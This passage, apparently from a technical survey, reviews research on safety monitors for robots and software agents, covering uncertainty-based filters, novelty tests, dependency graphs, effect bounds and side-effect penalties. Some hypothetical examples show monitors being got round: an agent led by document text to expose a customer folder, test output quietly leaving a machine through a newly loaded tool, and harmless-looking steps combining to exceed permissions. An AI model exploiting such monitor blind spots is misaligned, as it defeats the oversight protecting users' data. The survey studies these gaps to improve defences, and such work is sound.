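Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. They trained on 1,000 safe runs, none of which entered the failure area. They then compared filters built on different signals, setting each threshold from the same held-out runs. The filter that used a density model of the latent state alone caught 56 percent of the unsafe states. Adding the action to the density model raised this to 87 percent. UNISafe's ensemble caught 95 percent, but it also flagged 7 percent of the safe states, compared with 1 and 2 percent for the density models. The large gain from adding the action supports the idea that a hallucinated state can look ordinary by itself.

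This test gave weaker evidence for separating epistemic uncertainty from chance. UNISafe's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states it classified correctly, was 94 percent. An ensemble score that did not separate the two reached 93 percent.

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions. "Known failures only" refers to LatentSafe, an earlier filter that does not measure uncertainty.

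| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with LatentSafe but replaced about five times as many actions. The version that used total uncertainty, which also responds to randomness, had even fewer failures, but it intervened in half of all actions and left 28 percent of attempts unfinished. Isolating epistemic uncertainty here mainly helped the robot finish more attempts.

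Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it over. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than LatentSafe did. They do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it works. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even where data are plentiful, and that the ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

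### Comparing the prediction with what happened

An unknown disturbance may not show up in the world model's inputs. For example, the backup program on the file server might stop working after an update while every folder and setting looks the same. The world model has plenty of data on this state, but the data describe the server before the update. In such cases, the monitor needs to compare the world model's predictions with what happens.

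Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, developed a test for lasting changes of this kind. They used DreamerV2, a world model that keeps a summary h of the history, receives an image x and forms a latent state z. The test compares four versions of the model's estimate of z: one from both history and image, one from history alone, one from the image alone, and one from neither. Let h₀ stand for an empty history. The current observation is normal if

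KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The left side measures how far the new image moves the estimate away from what the history predicted. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on an estimate made without any input. In a familiar world, the history predicts the image well, so the left side stays small. A new kind of event increases the left side and may also reduce the right side, because the network has not learned to interpret such an image. If the right side is negative, the test always flags the observation, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

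On the file server, let z be only whether the backup is complete, and let a backup report take the place of the image. The probabilities of "complete" might be as follows:

| | History and report | History only | Report only | Neither | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Night after the faulty update | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 0.48 |

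The ordinary night passes the test, but the night after the update fails because 2.65 is greater than 0.48. A network fault that made one backup fail would produce the same numbers, so one violation does not prove that the server has changed permanently.

Users of this test do not have to choose a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing one usually requires some idea of the changes to expect, which a novelty detector lacks. They tried the test on grid mazes, Atari games and simulated robots, with changes such as lava in a maze or invisible cars in a traffic game. They report an advantage over RIQN, an earlier method that requires users to tune a threshold and a drift setting. However, the test needs a well-trained world model, because early in training, when the model predicts poorly, the test classifies every new observation as novel.

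The test also needs the actual image x, which is available only after the agent acts, so it can't prevent the first harmful action. A robot in a changed maze may still have time to stop if an alarm comes after one step. But if the file-server agent deletes the payroll table and its only backup in one command, the test can detect the loss only after it has happened.

### When the models agree and are wrong

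Work from 2026 has found weaknesses in ensemble disagreement, the signal UNISafe depends on. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied latent world models that predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next. They trained world models on four simulated control tasks, such as running and hopping, and added an ensemble of five predictors. They then predicted 50 steps ahead from the states where the ensemble agreed most and from those where it disagreed most.

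From the unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, while the error in the predicted position of the robot's body kept growing. Berger and colleagues explain this by an "attractor" effect, in which the predicted path drifts towards parts of the latent space where the model has a lot of data. The ensemble members agree there, but the real robot is in a different state. By contrast, a model that worked directly with measurements of the body became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty stayed high.

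The models also predicted higher rewards than the robots would have received, perhaps because robots tend to perform well in the familiar regions. Similarly, if most of the file server's records come from successful clean-ups, a long prediction could drift towards a tidy server with all its backups intact, whatever the agent had proposed.

Berger and colleagues consider ensemble disagreement informative about a single step, but not about the error that builds up over a long prediction. UNISafe has some protection because V keeps the worst margin along the path, so one step above the threshold is enough for an alarm, even if disagreement falls afterwards. But UNISafe would miss a path on which every step adds a small error and disagreement stays below the threshold.

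Their evidence for the attractor effect comes from two-dimensional projections of the latent states, and they describe this part of the analysis as qualitative. They also selected the unfamiliar starting states for high disagreement, so the experiment can't show how often an ensemble fails to detect an unfamiliar state.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and was no higher inside the zone than outside it. All members of the ensemble had learned from runs at the normal speed, so they agreed on a wrong prediction.

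The remedy uses prediction error measured while the system is running. After each step, the filter records the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation. It then chooses a radius that most of the recent errors did not exceed, searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction, and uses the lowest safety value it finds. If the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost as it would using the predicted state alone. After large errors, the radius grows, so the search can include less safe states and the filter intervenes earlier.

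The radius is an adjustable percentile of the recorded errors. In the robot-arm experiments, the target is for 20 percent of the errors to exceed the radius, so the filter starts at the 80th percentile. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by 4 points and each error inside lowers it by 1, so the adjustments balance when one error in five is outside. An upper limit on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that have no physical meaning. The filter is most cautious at the start, when few errors have been recorded, because it uses this limit as its radius.

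In the car test, the error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the predictions by changing the time between steps or delaying the images. UNISafe, whose score had been too low in the car test, had the fewest failures under these disturbances, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks.

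When a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin, both filters prevented many failures on unusually forceful throws. With delayed images, the best competing filter prevented failure in only half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It suits a car that makes many small errors before it reaches an obstacle. On the file server, the payroll move would produce no error until the next backup report. If the database remained intact, the agent could still move it back, and the monitor would judge later moves more cautiously, but the agent could not correct an irreversible deletion.

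Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, try to improve the signal that is available beforehand. They argue that a state and an action can each be familiar while their combination is not, and that a network may still make a sharp prediction for the combination. This is the situation in the payroll example. Their model, LucidWM, therefore estimates separately how much evidence supports a transition. If S is the amount of evidence and W a fixed starting weight, the doubt is

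u = W / (W + S)

With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1 percent, and evidence of 2 gives 50 percent. The network outputs the amount of evidence, so it could in principle give a high value for any input. To prevent this, training constantly pushes the evidence towards zero, and only transitions that occurred in training push it back up.

LucidWM also accumulates doubt along a predicted path. It converts each step's doubt, u, into a trust value of (1 − u) / (1 − 0.01), where 0.01 is the lowest doubt the model can output, and multiplies the trust values of all steps so far. After ten steps with a doubt of 10 percent each, the product is 0.39. Since no trust value is greater than 1, the product can't rise if the prediction later reaches familiar states. This addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found, as long as the doubt rises at the step where the path leaves the data.

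Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with seventeen other signals on four kinds of world model. In one test, they opened a maze door that had been shut during training and checked whether each signal was higher for images of the new room. LucidWM had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.96, while those for prediction entropy ranged from 0.31 to 0.75. An ensemble of complete DreamerV3 models scored 0.21, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the ordinary models made sharp predictions for it and scored it as especially familiar.

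The divergence on the left side of Zollicoffer and colleagues' inequality also did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.24 and 0.52. This shows that surprise by itself can miss a real change, but it does not refute their test, which compares that divergence with two others.

Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM differently for actions that have not yet run, by replacing the actions in a predicted sequence with random ones. On one version of a simulated walking robot, average doubt rose by 30 percent, while entropy rose by 3 percent. They also gave an agent a rule to turn around when doubt stayed high. In a single pair of runs in a maze with one repainted area, the rule shortened the agent's route to a goal from 362 steps to 190. All these tests use games and simulated robots, and LucidWM needs access to the internals of a particular type of world model.

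### Language models as world models

Monitors for software agents often use a language model to make predictions. SafePred, the desktop monitor by Chen and colleagues, predicts the next screen and then the action's effect on the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It does not predict the screens in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predictions unreliable.

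The SafePred paper gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The change works for that project, but other programs that depend on the old version stop working. A check of the current screen would find nothing wrong. SafePred is meant to predict the later damage and compare it with a list of safety policies that a language model has extracted from written rules.

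SafePred lists the policies that each candidate action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. The agent may choose any action whose score does not exceed a threshold. If no action qualifies, SafePred returns an explanation of the risk, and the agent revises its action and its plan, up to a maximum number of attempts. Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6 percent on two benchmarks and, on one of them, task performance up to 21.4 percent better than with monitors that judge only the current state.

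The risk score depends only on the violations the model predicts, not on the model's uncertainty. If the language model assumes that the backup program covers every drive, it will list no violation for the payroll move, and the score will be the same as for a move the model predicts reliably.

Zhao and colleagues examined whether predictions of this kind make agents safer. They compared agents that worked without predictions, agents that could consult a predictor, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. The agents did digital office work in one environment and simulated household tasks in the other. The office score, from 0 to 100, measures how well an agent kept to limits on tools, files and information. The household score is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the available checks confirmed that it did so safely.

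| Agent's model | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: required | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

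A required check raised the office safety score for all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In the household tasks, it helped only one model and reduced safe success for the other three. Optional predictions had no consistent effect in either environment, partly because agents often didn't use them. In office work, agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 percent of runs. They then usually changed their planned action, but at most 20 percent of the recorded changes replaced an unsafe action with a safe one.

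Compared with no prediction, the required check used 6.31 times as many tokens in office work and 3.15 times as many in household tasks. It also reduced the GLM agent's office task-completion score from 85.7 to 77.3.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead for office work and three for household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although the decline was not steady for every model. Overall accuracy often hid this weakness. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never predicts a risk is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five. Similarly, a file-server monitor could be accurate on ordinary moves and still fail to foresee a missing backup several steps later.

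In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the predictions before the agent received them. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, the Qwen agent's office safety score was 3.5 points higher than with normal predictions, but its task-completion score was 10.5 points lower. They conclude that safety gains need not come from a prediction's content. However, four of their five changes kept the original judgement of "risky" or "not risky", so the check could still block the same kinds of action. These results show that the agent could do without the explanation, but not that the risk judgement was useless.

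Only one change reversed the judgement itself. With that change, the safety score rose to 90.1 but the task-completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets very little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score does not prove that the monitor detected the dangerous actions.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with observed results from a separate copy of the environment. This removed most of the uncertainty about each action's immediate effect, but the Qwen agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and some violations still occurred later in the runs. On the file server, even a perfect prediction of the next state would show only that the payroll database was on its new drive. The monitor would still need information showing that the backup depends on which drive holds the database.

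## Whether an unfamiliar state can change a protected variable

The monitor can use a record of dependencies, such as the one between a database's drive and its backup, to identify which unfamiliar features could change a protected variable.

### What "can affect" means

Suppose the agent proposes an action that leads to the predicted next state s′. This state can affect a protected variable v if some sequence of later steps from s′ gives v a different value than it would have had if the agent had done nothing. If v, such as the age of the latest backup, only has to stay within limits, a difference counts only if it takes v outside them.

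The later steps include any action the monitor would allow without special permission. They also include events outside the agent's control, such as the nightly backup, and these must be the same on both sides of the comparison. Otherwise, a correction the finance office makes to the payroll table tomorrow would count as an effect of today's action.

The sequence can be empty, because some actions, such as moving the customer folder into "Shared projects", change v at once. The payroll move does harm later. It changes neither the payroll table nor the existing backups, but after the next nightly backup the server has no complete backup less than a day old. The server would have had one if the agent had done nothing.

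Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a similar comparison to decide which actions of an agent should carry an insurance charge. A contract designates certain external components, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions:

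- The probabilities for the next value of at least one designated component differ from those after a no-op.
- The agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and instantly, within limits of time and cost set in the contract.

The first condition covers only the next step, so it would miss the payroll move if the contract designated just the payroll table and the backups. Chen accounts for later consequences when calculating the price, by comparing the losses at the end of the run with those after a safer substitute action.

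The second condition does not suit every protected variable. If the agent opens the customer folder to all employees for ten seconds, someone may read the files before it restores the setting, and it cannot undo that disclosure. A monitor can therefore exempt reversible changes to a folder's location, but not changes to who may read confidential files.

### Tracing dependencies backwards

The monitor can't try every sequence of later steps, so it uses a dependency graph. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from x to y if the value of x can influence the next value of y. Starting from a protected variable, the monitor follows the arrows backwards and collects every variable it reaches. Engineers who verify hardware and software call this set the cone of influence.

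Program slicing applies the same idea to code. *SLICEMATE* (2025) defines a slice as the parts of a program that affect the values at a specific location. Conventional tools build a dependence graph of the program and find the statements that have a path to that location, as *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains.

On the file server, the cones might contain the following variables:

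| Protected variable | Direct influences | Influences further back |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the customer files | Their sharing settings, membership of the support team | Their location, the sharing settings of the enclosing folder |
| A complete recent backup | The list of drives that the backup program covers, free space on the backup disk | The location of each database, the type of each drive, storage in use |
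| The payroll table | Edits to the payroll database | Who may edit it, the finance office's approvals |

Suppose the agent proposes to move some old customer files into an archive that an administrator created this morning. The location is unfamiliar, and it is in the cone of the first variable because the files inherit the archive's sharing settings. If all 400 employees can open the archive, they can read the customer files after the move.

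The agent then proposes to convert old meeting notes to a file type that the server has never held. The file type influences which program opens the notes and which icon they have. No arrow leads from either to a protected variable, so the new file type can't affect any of the three. If the backup program skipped unrecognised file types, there would be an arrow from the file type to the backup, and this conclusion would change.

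The method works because a cone contains everything that influences its members, so their next values depend only on their current values and the step taken. If two states agree on all the variables in the cone, they will still agree on them after taking the same step, and so after any shared sequence of steps. The monitor can therefore ignore everything outside the cone when it compares a state with its reference set. If the variables in the cone match those of a recorded state, the protected variable has the same possible futures as it had in that state.

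This also covers unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, such as the payroll database being on drive C while the backup excludes that drive. Both variables are in the backup's cone, so the monitor has to check them together.

A cone shows that one variable influences another, but not the direction of the effect. Storage use is in the backup's cone because the data must fit on the backup disk, so the record low in the earlier example is an unfamiliar value of a relevant variable. To classify that state as harmless, the monitor also needs a rule that less data never makes a backup fail for lack of space.

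The graph does not need to describe how the agent makes decisions, because the definition of "can affect" already covers every permitted sequence of actions, whatever the reason for it. For example, a document on the server might contain text that persuades the agent to open the customer folder. *AgentFlow* (2026) includes the agent in its graphs and searches them for chains that run from a prompt through an agent to a sensitive tool. This helps find where an attacker could get in, but on the file server it would connect every document the agent reads to every command it can run, so the meeting notes would look as dangerous as the open archive.

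Records of past runs are a poor source of dependency arrows for unfamiliar states. *AgentTriage* (2026) starts from one decisive effect in a recorded run and traces its dependencies backwards, which helps to explain an incident afterwards. But if every database has always been on a drive that the backup covers, the records contain no evidence that the choice of drive matters. *AgentArmor* (2025) also starts from the record of a run, but adds known properties of the tools from a registry. AgentFlow's graph represents possible dependencies instead of only those in a single run, and a monitor needs this kind of graph for states that have never occurred.

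### Why the bound must include too many effects

A missing arrow in the graph can lead to a false proof that a dangerous state is harmless, while an unnecessary arrow leads to extra checking or a false alarm. To rule out an effect on a protected variable, the monitor therefore needs an upper bound on the state's effects, which is a set that contains every possible effect and perhaps some impossible ones.

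Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, explain why a monitor can't compute the exact set of effects that an agent could produce from the current state through any finite sequence of permitted actions. Those actions include running programs. Suppose the agent writes a script that opens the customer folder once a long calculation has finished. To decide whether the script will ever open the folder, the monitor would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Outside services are a further obstacle because the monitor can't inspect them.

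Zhang and Zhang therefore use a larger set A#, with A ⊆ A#. If A# contains no change to the payroll table, neither does A. If A# does contain one, A might too, so the monitor can't rule the change out.

*Agent-Native by Design* (2026) shows how a compiler for agent programs builds such a bound. The compiler records which locations each piece of code may read or write, and whether the code contacts other applications, calls a model or schedules further work. It treats two names as overlapping if they might refer to the same location. If it has neither a function's code nor a description of the function's effects, it treats those effects as unknown. Similarly, if a shortcut called "Old stuff" might lead to the customer folder, the file server's monitor should treat a change to one as a possible change to the other.

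For a single action a in state S, Zhang and Zhang state the requirement as

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

Req(a) is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as part of the request, and Eff(S, a) is the set that actually occurs. Suppose the monitor allows only requests within the agent's current permissions P, which must stay within a ceiling B that the user fixed beforehand. Then

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

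and no action can have a protected effect outside the ceiling.

The state S appears only on the left side of the requirement, so an unfamiliar state can make an ordinary action violate it. For example, a request to move last month's invoices into the archive covers only their location. If an administrator has since connected the archive to a service that publishes its contents on a website, the same move also publishes the invoices.

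Zhang and Zhang give a similar case in which a coding agent is allowed to edit files and run tests on its own machine. The surrounding software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then runs the tests and sends their output to that tool. The request mentions only a local test, so the monitor allows it, but the output leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this any number of times, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly each time. A tool that keeps its name but calls a different program can cause the same problem.

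Changes that are harmless individually can also break the bound when combined. In another example from Zhang and Zhang, an agent adds a software package and then edits a configuration file. Both steps are permitted, but together they open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main open problem of their model. They recommend recalculating A# before every action, since a list of individually approved changes would not show their combined effect. On the file server, an administrator might make an archive of press releases public, and the agent, which has permission to use any archive, might later make old customer files public by moving them there.

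Even a correct bound on effects does not cover the flow of information. If the agent copies customer addresses into a status report and sends it out, the customer folder still has only 12 readers, even though the addresses have left it. Tether addresses this by tracing sensitive data from file to file, and the monitor would need a similar method to protect the data as well as the folder. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model without experiments, so their work does not show how often any of these failures happen in practice.

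### When a language model finds no effect

A monitor could also ask a language model whether the new state can affect a protected variable. This requires no graph, and the model may use facts about backup software that nobody wrote down. But the answer "I found no effect" is much weaker than a proof that there is none.

Research on program slicing gives some idea of the errors to expect. "Static Program Slicing Using Language Models" reports that models often omit relevant statements or include irrelevant ones, and sometimes produce code that is not in the original program. In one example, a model included two lines that swap the values of variables unrelated to the result in question. That error would slow a monitor down, but an omission could hide a threat. If a cone contains 20 dependencies and a model has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, it finds all 20 only 36 percent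 of the time.

SLICEMATE, by contrast, uses several language-model agents and no explicit dependency graph. Its developers report that it was far more accurate than conventional tools on 2,200 hand-labelled programs of up to 8,577 lines. Conventional tools are slow on large programs and often fail on incomplete code. A real file server is more like these cases than like a textbook example, so a monitor that requires a complete graph may seldom produce an answer.

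But high average accuracy does not establish an upper bound. A slice that contains 99 of 100 relevant statements scores well, even if the missing statement is the one that connects the new drive to the backup. The monitor can check a positive answer more easily than a negative one, because a negative answer contains no path to check. For example, if the answer is that the archive exposes the customer files because they inherit its settings, the monitor can look up the settings and confirm it.

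A proof from a dependency graph also depends on assumptions. *Agent-Native by Design* assumes that its "trusted declarations" for some functions are correct. If a language model drew the graph, the proof won't account for any arrow the model left out. The advantage of the graph is that an administrator can inspect and correct each assumption.

For these reasons, the monitor should have three possible answers:

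| Answer | What the monitor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect | An upper bound on the effects that contains no change to the protected variable | Meeting notes in a new file type |
| Can affect | A specific sequence of steps that changes the variable | Customer files in an archive open to all employees |
| Unknown | Neither of these | The payroll database on a new drive, if nobody has described which drives the backup program covers |

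A path in the graph isn't enough to conclude "can affect", because the graph deliberately includes too many arrows. If a language model looks for an effect and finds none, the answer remains "unknown". In the payroll case, someone could find the answer by checking the backup program's list of drives. A "cannot affect" verdict holds only while the graph remains correct, which matters if the monitor stores the verdict for later.

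### When the state description leaves out what matters

Dependency analysis can find a threat only among variables in the state description. If the monitor does not track drive types, the backup's cone cannot contain them, and the monitor cannot distinguish the payroll move from any other. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies the harmful effects of such omissions for learned descriptions.

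Filters like UNISafe judge an action from a latent state. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. A filter that must block every harmful action therefore has to refuse the safe action too.

Exact matches between latent states are rare, so Mootz and colleagues group similar combinations of latent state and action into cells. The "overlap" is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell j contains aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe transitions, then

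overlap = (sum of aⱼ over all cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

For a filter that makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse while accepting no unsafe ones in the data. This is because it must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, along with all the safe transitions there, but can accept every other cell.

Suppose the file server's records contain 950 harmless moves and 50 harmful ones, and the abstraction includes only whether a folder is shared. If 600 of the harmless moves are in the same cell as a harmful one, the overlap is 600/950, or 63 percent. If adding the number of readers to the abstraction reduces the 600 to 95, the overlap falls to 10 percent.

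In the experiment, a planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block was visible in the camera images but did not affect the measured position and speed of the ball. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then judges its latent states.
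- The safety labels are also part of the world model's training.
- A separate network learns its own latent state from the safety labels alone.

They set the threshold of each filter so that it accepted about 2 percent of all hazards.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
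| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate safety network, only 6 percent ended against a wall and 1 percent against the block.

Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model failed to distinguish the scenes in any pair. It rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in 116. The images showed the block, but the latent state did not retain it. The separate safety network distinguished the scenes in 86 percent of pairs, while the world model trained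 with safety labels did so in only 10 percent.

All three filters missed about the same share of hazards overall, but the first missed more than 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. The overall miss rate hid this weakness. Similarly, a file-server monitor could have a low overall miss rate and still overlook most threats that involve the type of drive.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of groups of latent states reduced it to 84–86 percent for the ordinary world model and 37 percent for the safety network. The overlap exceeds the share of safe actions that the trained filters refused, because those filters can distinguish cases within a cell and may accept a few hazards. It is therefore more useful for comparing descriptions than for predicting how often a filter will refuse. The experiment used only one maze and one world model. At a looser threshold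 that accepted 20 percent of hazards, the three designs refused about the same number of safe actions.

The file server's designers could treat mixed cells as a warning. A cell is mixed when the same kind of move from the same abstract state sometimes leads to an incomplete backup and sometimes does not. The abstraction may be missing a relevant variable, or the outcomes may differ by chance. Adding the variable helps only if the monitor can observe it. For example, a second network can recover a block that the first one left out when it processed the image, but not a block that the camera never recorded.

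### Asking about variables that nobody listed

The list of protected variables can also be incomplete, as in the earlier log-file example. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) deals with this by dividing the features of a state into three groups. The agent may change "free" features and must leave "locked" ones alone. It treats "unknown" features as locked until the user gives permission.

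This rule is safe as long as the agent can predict what its plan will change, but it may force the agent to take a slow route or leave it with no plan. Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so Zhang and colleagues have the agent ask only about relevant features, meaning those that the best plan would change under at least one possible set of answers.

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes require moving one of two boxes or opening a door. A third box and another door are not on any route that could become the best one, so the robot never needs to ask about them. To find the relevant features, the algorithm does the following:

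1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that all unknown features are free, and notes which of them the plan changes.
2. It locks different combinations of the noted features and finds the best plan for each combination.
3. It adds any further features that these plans change, and repeats the second step until no new ones appear.

In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant. These four features have 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 because an earlier plan provides the answer.

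The robot may ask a single question about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose, across all possible true answers, by asking that question instead of a better one. Suppose the file-server agent has to free up space and may ask about one feature. It knows it may remove duplicates, but that takes 120 minutes. Deleting logs would take 10 minutes, compressing videos 30 and moving old mail 40, but the agent doesn't know whether it may do any of these three.

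| Question | Worst case | Time with this question | Time with a better question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Only the videos are free | 120 min | 30 min | 90 min |
| Videos | Only the logs are free | 120 min | 10 min | 110 min |
| Mail | Only the logs are free | 120 min | 10 min | 110 min |

The agent should ask about the logs. If the administrator replies that they are needed for an audit, the agent has to give up its fastest plan, but it avoids the harm.

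Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated mazes, each with ten carpets of unknown status. It always found the best question and took less time than an exhaustive search. A simpler method, which adds features to the question one plan at a time, did almost as well when few features were relevant but fell behind when there were many to choose from. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers consider an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds one or proves that none exists.

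These methods assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of the world, which is a strong assumption because learned models make prediction errors. The first method also assumes that permission to change one feature implies nothing about the others. The agent can ask only about features in its state description, so it cannot ask about the logs if the description leaves them out.

### Side-effect measures that need no list

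Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a measure that does not require a list of protected features. It measures how many states the agent can no longer reach because of its action. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it cannot. If s′ is the state after the action, s⁰ is the state after doing nothing, and N is the number of possible states, the loss is

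d = (1/N) × sum over all states y of max(R(s⁰; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

A more general version gives R values between 0 and 1, so that states which take longer to reach count for less.

Suppose the server holds ten files with no other copies, and each is either present or deleted. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the agent can reach all of them from the state with every file present. After it deletes one file, it can reach only the 512 states without that file, so d = 0.5. After two deletions, d = 0.75, and after ten, d = 0.999. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to s⁰, gives the maximum score of 1 in each case, so an agent that had deleted one file would have no reason to spare the other nine.

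The choice of s⁰ matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant, where a customer will eat the dish that reaches the end. If the agent compares each state with the starting state, the eaten dish counts as a loss, so the agent takes the food off the belt. If it instead compares each state with a world in which it never acted, it has no such reason to interfere. But an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

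Their solution compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It then projects both branches forward, with the agent inactive, to include delayed effects. For the payroll move, the branches differ after the next nightly backup. The agent can still restore last night's payroll table after a database failure in only one of them.

In small grid worlds, this combination avoided interference with the sushi, left the rescued vase alone and distinguished between larger and smaller irreversible changes. Attainable utility, a related measure that counts changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, did equally well. The experiments used a perfect simulator to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out all bad incentives.

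The exact calculation requires the reachability between every pair of states, so it is practical only for very small worlds. A file server described by 30 yes-or-no features has 2⁶⁰ pairs of states, more than a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline in some situations. In their example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. On a file server whose disk is about to fill up, inaction might damage the databases, and almost any deletion would look acceptable by comparison. Chen instead compares each action with a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, so the operator cannot choose a more convenient one after seeing the result. For deleting a table, the default is to record the proposed deletion without carrying it out.

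Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight. In the example with ten files, losing an old video incurs a penalty of 0.5, and so does losing the payroll table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but this requires some of the work that the measure was meant to avoid.

Reversible harm is harder to detect. If all employees can read the customer folder for an hour, the agent can restore the setting afterwards, so the measure registers no loss unless the state also records who opened the files. Conversely, the agent's task may require irreversible deletions, which the measure counts as losses. Krakovna and colleagues handle these during training by weighing the penalty against the reward for completing the task. A monitor has no such reward, but it could use a high score to decide which unlisted variables to ask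 a person about. It would then ask before the agent deleted the only copy of the log files, even if nobody had listed them.

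## Treating unseen states as safe, as dangerous or as unknown

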